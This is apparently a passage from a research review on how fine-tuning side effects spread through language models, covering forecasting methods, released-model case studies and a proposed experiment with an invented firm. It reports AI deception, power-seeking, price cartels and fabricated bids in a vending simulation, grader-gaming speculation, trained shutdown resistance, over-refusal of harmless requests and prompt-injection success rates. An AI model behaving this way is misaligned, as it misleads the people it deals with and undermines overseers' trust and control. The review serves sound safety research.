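When the researchers trained all the layers, one line fitted all five models well. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison. But R² was measured on the same models used to fit the lines. In a fairer test, where the line is fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

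The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. R² was lower for unsafe advice largely because the rates in untrained subjects sometimes varied little, so an error of the same size lowered R² more. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted the rates less well than the fifth model's average rate did.

The line is most useful for estimating the damage in other subjects without running every test again. A developer can't use it before training because it requires the new model's rate in the trained subject, which can be measured only after training. It also requires results from other models on the same two subjects.

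### Training only the later layers

Changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along the same line. Stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, and smaller added weights both reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers.

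A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the height of the line may also change. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore matched 302 pairs of runs that had learned unsafe advice almost equally well. In each pair, they trained the first layers in one run and the last layers in the other. Over all 1,450 comparisons on untrained subjects, training the last layers instead of the first reduced unsafe advice by a median of 2 percentage points. But where both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

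The absolute rates of unsafe answers depended heavily on the judge. In the medical tests, the main judge classified up to 98% of a model's answers as unsafe, compared with at most 25% under the stricter criteria from the insecure-code study. The relationship between the medical and DIY rates remained roughly linear under both, and training the last layers still gave the lower slope.

The choice of layers made no such difference for sycophancy. The lines for the first and last layers both lay close to the diagonal, so a model that agreed with mistaken users about law did so about equally often on other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily. The wording of the prompts may contribute, since in the paper's examples from law and medicine, users give their name and then state a false belief. If the prompts on other subjects follow the same pattern, the model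 may be responding to a familiar kind of request, as the overlap account would predict.

It is unclear why later layers limit the spread of unsafe advice. Steering had its strongest effect in the middle layers, but the slopes showed no matching trend, so where steering works best does not explain where learning makes a behaviour spread. The same decline in slope appeared when the researchers trained a model to answer reading questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text. The effect of depth may therefore be a general property of fine-tuning that has little to do with values or personas.

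### Forecasts from the training data

A forecast made before training has to rely on the data and the original model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training by changing the model's activations. They ran every training example through the original model, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged them at each layer. While the model answered test questions, they added a multiple of this average:

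new activation = old activation + α × average activation of the training data

In this formula, α sets the strength of the change. The predicted rate of a behaviour is how often the altered model shows it.

The method was tested on datasets written by models told to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City. As in other experiments on subliminal learning, filters had removed anything that obviously revealed the preference. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found signs of it in the remaining text. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

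| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. A forecast for pandas in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also got the direction right but missed most of the change, predicting a rate of 23.2% when the observed rate was 63.4%.

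The reduction in the New York result is probably a general effect of fine-tuning, because training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also reduced the rate, to 0.8%. The model trained on the New York data was slightly more likely to choose the city than this control, but the general effect was far larger. A method that looks only for traces of a preference in the data will miss general effects like this one.

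The forecast for Reagan fell short because the model broke down before the predicted preference became very strong. Increasing α from 1 to 2 generally raised the rate a little, to around 20%, but at 3 the model began producing repetitive nonsense. Training can make many coordinated changes to the weights, and adding one average to the activations evidently can't reproduce them all.

The choice of α also raises doubts about whether these were true forecasts. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and describe the one they chose both as giving the best result and as the largest at which the model remained coherent. Only the second rule can be applied without knowing the outcome. They also treated small predicted changes as zero, using thresholds that differed between models and tasks.

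The method takes less computing time than fine-tuning, however. For Qwen3-14B it took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for fine-tuning. It could serve as an early warning if the developer already knew which preferences to test, but it would not identify Veldan as something to test unless someone had thought to ask about the firm.

### People and models as forecasters

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to forecast datasets' side effects by reading the data. The study used 64 datasets that varied in how hard these effects were to predict, and 21 researchers passed an attention check. For each dataset, they chose one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving or writing as though it were the nineteenth century. They saw ten examples at first and could open all of the roughly 150.

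Most of the datasets caused more than one of these behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time under this rule. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86% of trials.

One common side effect raised both scores. Resistance to shutdown appeared after training on 67% of the datasets, so always predicting it, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers. The forecasting model also usually chose this answer when it did not choose the main behaviour associated with a dataset. Counting only the main behaviour, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model's advantage is therefore real, but its 86% score overstates how well it predicted the effects specific to each dataset.

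Larger models were not always better forecasters. The researchers were right more often when they felt surer. They spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and might have done better with more time. Some of the datasets were also hard by design. Their score is not an estimate of how well a team would do when reviewing its own ordinary training data.

Choosing from a list is also much easier than the task a developer faces, because a side effect may involve something nobody thought to list, such as a small firm that once sponsored a festival.

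Training a small model first avoids some of these difficulties. Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets that had caused side effects in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used them to train five other models. About 82% caused the same side effect in a related 14-billion-parameter model, and 72% did so in all five. That share fell to 53% among datasets whose main side effect all three automated readers had failed to predict. The study left out datasets that caused no side effects in the small model, so it can't measure how many side effects a small-model trial would miss.

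Chance differences between training runs limit every method. When Ye and colleagues repeated the training with the same model and data, some datasets did not cause the same side effect, so a good forecast would have to give a probability instead of a single answer.

The table below compares the predictors. Their scores use different measures, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better forecast.

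| Predictor | What it needs | How well it does |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of value descriptions (Liu and colleagues) | The wording of each value | Correlation of 0.05 with the real effects |
| Similarity of activations (Liu and colleagues) | Access to the model's internals, and responses for and against each value | Correlation of up to 0.45; limit of about 0.89 for any similarity measure |
| Effects measured in another model (Liu and colleagues) | A separate training run for every value | Correlation of 0.87–0.94 with the same training method, 0.58–0.69 with a different one |
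| Probit line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Results from other models, and the new model's behaviour in the trained subject | Median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy; typical error of about 10 points |
| Average activations of the training data (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | The data, access to the model's internals and a list of preferences to test | Right direction for three of four targets in Qwen3-14B; one forecast 76 points too low |
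| Researchers who read the data (Ye and colleagues) | Examples from the dataset and a list of possible behaviours | 63% correct, against 50% for guessing |
| A frontier model that reads the data (Ye and colleagues) | The same | 86% correct, against 50% for guessing |
| A trial on a small model (Ye and colleagues) | One cheap training run and tests for each behaviour | 82% of the side effects found also appeared in a larger related model; missed effects unknown |

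## Side effects observed in the training of released models

Developers train a model in several stages on many datasets before releasing it. The side effects of one dataset may offset those of another, and later safety training may remove side effects from earlier stages. Released models therefore show which side effects survive the whole process. Identifying the dataset that caused a side effect is harder, because developers rarely train a second copy that leaves out only that dataset, and outsiders usually can't see the data.

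### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8.

The company discusses the problem alongside results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes some suppliers as adversarial. The score is the final bank balance, so a lie that secures a better price can raise it.

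Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview all behaved deceptively and sought power in the simulation. Andon Labs did not find this behaviour in Opus 4.8, which still took part in price cartels but did so less than its predecessors. Opus 4.8 also made much less money, which Anthropic attributes to the model falling for scams more easily and negotiating less well.

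The table compares the two models in the simulation and in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The injection figures are for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
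| Successful attacks during computer use, one attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Computer-use test cases where at least one of 200 attempts succeeded | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Successful attacks during web browsing, per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic does not link the injection results to the removed training, though a model without training against adversarial agents might well be easier to attack. The computer-use test had only 14 cases, and the browsing results suggest the opposite. The browsing comparison is also biased against Opus 4.7, because testers had developed those attacks against it.

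Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but its account of Opus 4.7 does not explain how it traced the dishonesty or compare copies trained with and without the business tasks. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't show whether those tasks caused the dishonesty, because the two models may differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 also improved on tests unrelated to running a business. For instance, its overconfidence score was a tenth of Opus 4.7's, and it was the first Claude model never to misreport flawed results in one evaluation. Those gains could mean the business training had done very broad damage, or they could come from other changes.

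The dishonesty may not have spread far. If bluffing earned more reward in the business tasks, reinforcement learning would have made it more common, just as it made a model follow users' suggestions when those suggestions were often right. The dishonesty in Vending-Bench would then be a trained habit appearing in a similar setting. On the persona account, success through sharp dealing suggests that the Assistant is a ruthless trader, so the model should also become less honest about medicine or law. On the overlap account, dishonesty should decrease as tasks become less like bargaining. A chain of associations would require a link, such as a learned liking for profit that spreads to whatever the model associates with profit.

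Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two copies on the same business tasks and penalising lies in only one. They could then test both copies on subjects unrelated to business. Anthropic is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical, which could provide part of this comparison.

Evidence from later models is inconclusive. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. Andon Labs suggests that models want to behave badly when training has rewarded it but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. If that is right, it counts somewhat against a general turn to malice, since a model that accepted being malicious would not need excuses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude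 Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run while fabricating supplier bids. Dishonesty may simply be profitable in these simulations, which would make it hard to train for profit without also rewarding deception.

Opus 4.8 still showed an unwanted trend after the business training was removed. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from its reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about ways to satisfy a grader that departed from the purpose of the task, and it mentioned graders and hidden tests more than earlier models had. This did not lead to more bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests. The trend fits the theory that varied training favours reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence because there is no copy trained on fewer environments to compare the model with.

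### Changes in Olmo 3's values during training

Outsiders can study Olmo 3 more closely because its developers have published its training data and versions of the model from each stage. Researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each of five stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning.

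They used 43,960 requests written by Jifan Zhang and colleagues in 2025, each of which involves a choice between two of 265 values. For every request, Claude Opus 4 had written sample answers that favoured or opposed each value to different degrees. Another model compared Olmo's answer with these samples to decide which value it favoured more. The researchers then ranked the values with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a score, s, such that:

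probability that A wins over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

For example, if A scores one point higher than B, the model should favour A in about 73% of requests where the two conflict.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO. The pretrained model complied with harmful requests because it was only predicting text. Instruction fine-tuning, which included data written for safety, raised values such as responsiveness to trauma. DPO then partly reversed this, raising values such as luxury and sexual freedom and lowering those associated with safety. The interpretability company Goodfire found that the DPO data made the model comply more with harmful requests, although the developers had curated it.

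Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The researchers suggest this is because Olmo's tasks at that stage had answers a program could check and did not involve people's preferences. That would also fit with vigji's experiment, which did not find more reward-seeking in Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning. The result may not apply to models such as Opus 4.7, whose training included business skills.

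Many of these values may have moved together because of how the test measures them. For some values, the answers that favour them most are refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by refusing to copy a book. Any training that makes a model refuse less will appear to weaken many values at once. In a second version of the test, written without refusals, the same values still tended to move together, though less strongly. Inside the models, the values differed mainly along two directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic.

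The researchers could only partly trace these changes to the data. After DPO, Olmo sometimes endorsed the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. A method based on activations scored each training example for its influence on this behaviour. The highest-scoring example favoured compliance over refusal and the lowest-scoring one favoured refusal, but the scores don't explain why the compliant examples prevailed. Some example will score highest for any behaviour, so finding it doesn't establish the cause.

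The researchers therefore tried to predict the changes from the whole dataset. They calculated how closely the average training example pointed towards each value, using the model's activations, its gradients or a separate model's representation of the text. The predicted order of the changes usually correlated positively with the actual order, even when they used only 1% of the data. But much of this success may come from predicting whether the model would become safer or less safe overall. For a dataset of buggy code, activations predicted the changes moderately well, but the text representation failed, presumably because the prompts looked harmless.

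Preference data can have the opposite of its intended effect. Olmo became less safe when trained on a public dataset meant to make models less harmful. The method had predicted that it would become safer, because the preferred answer in each pair is safer than the rejected one. But even the preferred answers were much more harmful than what Olmo would have written itself, so raising their probability made Olmo more harmful. A developer who compared only the two answers in each pair would miss this problem.

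The model's existing values also affected how much it changed. The researchers trained one copy on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs and another on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped. The swapped pairs shifted values towards refusal more than the original pairs shifted them away from it. The fine-tuned model already leaned towards safety, so reinforcing a tendency may be easier than reversing it. Neither this experiment nor the rankings test whether any value changed because of its link to another.

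### Behaviour triggered by the form of a prompt

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mistakes to the way developers assemble post-training from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. For example, if all the prompts in a coding dataset use formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

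They built a tool that searches for these failures automatically. It combines features of prompts, such as a subject or a restriction on the answer's format, and has a language model write prompts with those features. A judge scores the replies, and the next round uses the most successful features more often. The search selected 75 prompts for each model and behaviour, and the table shows how many of them produced a clear failure.

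| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unnecessary code | Ignores other needs, such as distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 4% | 60% |
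| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% | 100% |

The search selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the percentages don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use. The prompt features also came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made its weaknesses easier to find. But the failures were not limited to the exact wording of the prompts. When Murray and colleagues reworded 45 of the prompts for each test 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version, the models usually still failed in tens of percent of cases.

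The researchers could look for causes only in Tülu 3, because its training data is public. A second tool identified the feature of a prompt that seemed to trigger the wrong behaviour, then searched the fine-tuning data for the same pattern. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset or a narrow set of examples used to teach a broad idea. Many of the side effects came from supervised fine-tuning and remained after reinforcement learning, so later training does not reliably remove them.

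Most of these failures involve habits rather than values. They don't require a bridge item, because the model can learn a direct link between a kind of prompt and a kind of answer. If Veldan's rating fell only when a question used the same format as the disparaging reviews, such a link would be a more likely explanation than the sponsorship.

Other documented cases involve the subject of the training data or the way people judge answers. While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that alignment research transcripts in the training data had led the model to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real. Further training corrected this. In 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had become sycophantic after training on people's preferences. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so the training may have rewarded sycophancy directly.

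### When good values spread too little

Training can also generalize too little. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's overall judgement rather than the result of one experiment. It is consistent with the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on examples very similar to a test did little to reduce misbehaviour.

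Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of such a side effect. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, yet Andon Labs saw it deceive others for profit in Vending-Bench. Opus 4.8's answers to contested political questions can also shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. However, both models behave more consistently than less capable Claude models when testers present the same situation in different ways. This consistency does not guarantee that a value learned in conversation will carry over to running a business.

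The persona account may explain why bad advice about cars can make a model broadly harmful while good examples have only local effects. An Assistant that is kind only in conversation is almost as likely to give a kind answer to an easy question as one that is kind everywhere, so such an answer is much weaker evidence about the Assistant's character than harmful advice is. But harmful changes do not always spread more easily. Olmo's swapped preference pairs moved its values further towards safety than the original pairs moved them away from it. Researchers are also more likely to notice and publish a surprising harm than a good value that did not spread beyond the context in which they taught it.

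Finding the cause of a side effect may become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which leaves investigators less text to examine. The interpretability team now prioritises tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly by examining activations to find what a model was processing when it acted.

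## How to test whether values form a chain

Literature searches in late 2026 found no published experiment that applies second-order conditioning or sensory preconditioning to values in a language model. They also found no revaluation test, but they covered that subject less thoroughly, so one may exist. A few studies contain parts of the missing experiment.

### The closest published work

The closest test is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained models to value a grader, then had them read documents about what it liked. They also trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users or OpenAI's leadership instead. Each copy then read about 9,200 documents in which two parties liked opposite coding styles, such as two ways of building a list in Python.

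On short programming tasks, each copy tended to write in the style its favoured party liked. When the researchers swapped which style the grader liked and which the users liked, the grader-pleasing copy's use of one style changed by 81 percentage points.

This experiment varies both the link and the value, but the copies may have used a style to please their favoured party without coming to value the style itself. The researchers also did not reverse a copy's attitude to the grader to see whether its style would change.

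*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) created a link in the prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually favoured themselves over others, and when told in the prompt that they were Kingo, a fictional entity, they favoured Kingo. The model itself is the bridge item, but no training took place, so the result doesn't show whether learned values spread.

The cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues trained a link and then a preference, but some of its documents presented the opinions as the model's own. One was a review of Monterey Jack cheese signed by "Llama, Meta's AI Assistant".

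### A proposed experiment

The design proposed below uses two firms, Veldan and a rival, and two festivals, one of them a control. All four are invented, so pretraining supplies no link between them. Balesni and colleagues chose single-token names, and doing the same here would make the probabilities easier to read.

Every copy of the model is trained on link documents and value examples. The link documents are neutral news items about sponsorship. In half of the copies, Veldan sponsors the festival and its rival sponsors the control festival, and in the other half the two firms swap festivals. Each copy's value examples either praise the festival, disparage it or describe it neutrally, and they never mention a sponsor. Combining the two sponsorship arrangements, three verdicts and two training orders gives 12 kinds of copy.

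The table shows invented results for one order, as the percentage of questions on which the model chooses Veldan over its rival.

| | Festival praised | Festival described neutrally | Festival disparaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldan sponsors the festival | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| The rival sponsors the festival | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The neutral copies choose Veldan 55% of the time, perhaps because of how the name sounds. This doesn't bias the main comparison, which is between the two cells where Veldan should gain (60%) and the two where it should lose (50%), because anything that helps Veldan equally in every copy cancels out.

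A program can swap the firms' names in otherwise identical documents, so that only the names differ between the two sets. The documents also have to be free of opinion. *Story Imprinting* (2026) has a filter that can be adapted for this. In its stories, a helper's gestures hint that it likes or dislikes a task. Two models read every story and discarded it if either found a passage that stated the preference outright. Link documents need a stricter filter that also rejects hints, because praise or blame for a sponsor would give Veldan value directly.

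The same neutral model should write the texts for every condition, because a filter can miss traces of a biased model's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), a model instructed to love dolphins paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Models trained on its paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than models trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.

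Højmark and Scheurer (*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, 2026) had good results with about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens, and found that models used a taught fact more readily when the documents resembled the task. At one point, their generated texts contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. In a study of associations, a name repeated that often could become an unplanned bridge item.

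After each stage, the researchers should check that the model can name each sponsor and still rates the festival as it learned to, because later training can weaken the effects of earlier training. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, the copies acted for their favoured party in about 70% of cases before the document training and in 37–46% afterwards. If the model no longer values the festival by the time of the test, an unchanged rating for Veldan can't show whether values form a chain.

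Some variations would make the results easier to interpret:

- **A real bridge item.** Veldan sponsors a well-known event that the model already likes or dislikes. Models join a new fact to an old one more readily than they join two new ones, so this version checks whether the test can detect a chain at all.
- **One document or two.** In some copies, the same article reports the sponsorship and criticises the festival. These copies can link the firm directly to the criticism, so they show how large an effect to expect without a chain.
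- **Longer chains.** Veldan owns a firm that sponsors the festival, or supplies a firm that owns the sponsor. If each added link halves the effect, a difference of 10 points becomes 5 and then 2.5.
- **A hostile link.** The news items say that Veldan campaigned against the festival. If a bare association carries the value, disparaging the festival should still lower Veldan's rating. If the model uses the meaning of the link, the rating should rise.

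### What each account predicts

In the table, Veldan sponsors the festival unless the comparison says otherwise.

| Comparison | Chain | Persona | Overlap | Unspecific disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or disparage the festival | Veldan rises or falls with it | All firms move together, if the examples suggest different characters | Veldan moves with it, if the link documents made the two similar | Same shift after both |
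| Describe the festival neutrally | No change | Little change | Little change | Same shift as after praise or disparagement |
| Swap the sponsors | Effect moves to the rival | No difference | Effect moves to the rival | No difference |
| Rate the control festival | No change | Moves with everything else | Moves more than Veldan | Same shift whatever the verdict |
| Same verdict in a calm or sour tone | No difference | Sour tone has broader effects | Little difference | No difference |
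| Teach the link or the value first | Works in both orders if the model joins the links when it answers; only with value first if Veldan must store its own value | No difference | Works in both orders, if the two become similar | No effect of the link in either order |
| Reverse the festival's value | Veldan reverses if its value depends on the link, and stays if it has its own value | All firms move together, if at all | Veldan reverses | Same shift whatever the new verdict |
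| Use a real bridge item | Larger effect | No difference | No clear prediction | No difference |
| Put both facts in one document | Larger effect | No difference | Larger effect | No difference |
| Lengthen the chain | Weaker with each link | No difference | Depends on measured similarity | No difference |
| Allow written reasoning | Larger effect | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |

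The chain and overlap accounts make the same predictions more often than any other two. Both predict that the effect will move when researchers swap the sponsors, and that it will be larger when a single document contains both facts. The control festival is the best way to tell them apart. Before the value training, researchers can also measure how similar each copy's activations are for questions about Veldan and questions about the festival. Copies with more similar activations should show more spread if the overlap account is right, whereas recall of the sponsorship should matter more if the chain account is right.

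The persona account and the unspecific disturbance account both predict that the sponsorship makes no difference. Training models in opposite directions can distinguish the two accounts if the praise and the disparagement suggest different characters. If both suggest the same fair-minded critic, the sour version is the better test. Terry's sports-team models moved the same way after opposite training, which pointed to disturbance.

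Several causes may act at once. If disparaging the festival lowers Veldan's rating by 10 points and its rival's by 4, about 4 points of Veldan's fall probably have nothing to do with the sponsorship.

It would help to try the tests on a model in which the cause is already known. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* describes a way to build one. The method starts with a small set of added weights that makes a model give bad financial advice. The model underneath is then trained to love owls in batches where these weights are attached but frozen, and to answer normally in alternate batches where they are detached.

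The model behaved normally after the added weights were removed. But when it was then trained on bad financial advice, it named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. Training on two other harmful datasets instead gave rates of 64.2% and 74.2%. The love of owls had apparently become part of the misaligned persona. A similar model given a dislike of Veldan instead of a love of owls should show the persona pattern in the table, and the sponsorship should have no effect. If the tests indicated a chain in that model, they would be faulty.

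### Reversing the festival's value

The revaluation test begins with copies of the model in which Veldan's rating has already changed. The researchers save each copy's weights and continue training from them in three ways. One version learns the opposite verdict on the festival, a second gets more examples of the original verdict, and a third gets the same amount of unrelated neutral text. Since all three start from identical weights, any differences between them come from this last stage, apart from chance in the training. The neutral version shows how much of Veldan's change fades with further training on unrelated text.

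After the festival's rating has reversed, the researchers ask the model about Veldan and its rival without mentioning either festival. If Veldan's rating doesn't change, that is evidence for a stored value rather than overlap, because training that changed the festival's rating should also have changed the rating of anything the model represents similarly. As in the animal experiments, this result would not rule out that Veldan first got its value through a chain.

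If Veldan's rating reverses too, the model may be using the link when it answers. Alternatively, the new examples may have activated the model's representation of Veldan during training and changed its stored value, as in mediated learning. A version of the test without further training can help separate these possibilities. One prompt includes a statement that an inquiry has cleared the festival of its faults, and a comparison prompt includes the same statement about the control festival. If Veldan's rating recovers only after the prompt about its own festival, the model must have used the link while answering, because its weights did not change. However, that prompt also mentions the festival, so the model may use a link that it would not use otherwise.

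A reversal can also look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. But when the researchers evened out a seemingly minor property of the data without changing its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The new examples about the festival should therefore match the old ones in length, format and style, and differ only in the verdict.

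### Measuring the change

Researchers should choose the items, questions and expected directions before any training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out how much this matters in the original study of insecure code. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

One measure should come directly from the model's probabilities. The researchers ask which firm a customer should choose, list the names in both orders and calculate:

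preference for Veldan = ln[P(Veldan) ÷ P(rival)]

P is the probability that the model answers with a given name. A preference of 0 means the names are equally likely, and 0.41 means the model chooses Veldan 60% of the time. Højmark and colleagues use a similar logarithmic scale because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't go much lower or higher. A shift in preference that raises the percentage from 50 to 60 would raise it from 95 to only 96.6.

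Probabilities alone may not show what a model writes in long, open-ended answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the two measures in models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The financial model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time and the other two about 27%, but the average shift in preference towards fixed misaligned answers was 0.29 to 0.30 in all three on the validation set. The medical model had written the fixed answers, which may have affected the comparison. For Veldan, a model from outside the experiment should write any fixed answers.

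A judge model can score longer answers after a program replaces each firm's name with a neutral label, so that any associations the judge has with the names don't affect the scores. Domingues and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, rather than using a single score. They exclude answers for which the judge puts too little probability on either a score or a refusal. They also repeat the analysis with different cut-offs for coherence and misalignment.

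Coherence should be scored separately. Højmark and Scheurer found that document training made gpt-oss-120b trail off into gibberish in 2–10% of its answers, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. If disparaging examples cause more gibberish or refusals than praise does, the remaining answers may misrepresent the difference between their effects. The copies with neutral examples are the matched benign controls, and their coherence should be similar to that of the other copies.

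Every question needs a version that lets the model reason in writing and one that requires an immediate answer. If the model changes its rating of Veldan only when it can write out the sponsorship first, it can draw a conclusion from two facts but may not have acquired a new standing preference.

The researchers should also test Veldan's value at several points during training, because some effects of training appear later than others. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training on insecure code and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared.

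### How many training runs the experiment needs

Suppose the model chooses Veldan 50% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 384 answers per group. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390. A 5-point difference would need nearly 1,600 answers per group, and a 2.5-point difference about 6,300, which is why testing longer chains takes so many answers.

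But 390 answers from one trained copy are not independent, because they share any chance effects from that copy's training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code twice, changing only the random seed. One run showed clear emergent misalignment relative to its secure-code control, and the other showed no significant effect. If they had done only the run that showed misalignment, sampling thousands of answers from it would have made the effect look certain.

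The training run is therefore the real unit. If s is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs and m is the number of answers per run, the number of runs needed per group is about:

runs = 7.84 × 2 × (s² + 0.245 ÷ m) ÷ 0.1²

| Variation between runs (s) | 50 answers per run | 200 answers per run | 10,000 answers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 runs | 6 runs | 4 runs |
| 10 points | 24 runs | 18 runs | 16 runs |

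Collecting more than a few hundred answers barely reduces the number of runs needed. The formula also slightly underestimates that number when there are so few runs, so it is sensible to add one or two per group.

Only a pilot can show how large s is for Veldan. Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times, and the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. Chance alone would produce at least that much spread in about 200 answers. However, any two runs shared over 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

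If s is about 5 points, four runs of each kind of copy would be a reasonable start, for a total of 48. In each training order, eight runs would then favour Veldan and eight would disfavour it. Comparing the effect between the two orders would need about twice as many runs, even if the effect disappeared in one of them.

The researchers should also choose the main measure in advance, because the result can depend on the measure even with a large sample. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared preference transfer from smaller models to larger ones with transfer in the reverse direction, using 4,800 runs for each. The plain difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but the difference relative to the receiving model's initial preference was (p = 0.043).

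### Screening a dataset before use

A developer with an ordinary dataset can't run the whole experiment for everything the data mention. A shorter procedure would still find some unwanted links:

1. List what the dataset favours and disfavours, including things it judges only in passing. Ask the original model what it associates with each item, and ask in both directions, since some links work only one way.
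2. Choose the associated items that would matter if their value changed. Pair each with a similar item that has no link, and add some general questions about character and safety. Decide how large a change would be unacceptable.
3. Use cheap forecasts, such as those in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the study of Olmo 3's values, to extend the list. They can add items to test but should not remove any.
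4. Train several copies on the dataset and several on the same prompts with neutral answers. Use the settings planned for the real model where possible. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested 18 sizes of added weights, with three seeds for each, and found that even this choice can influence alignment.
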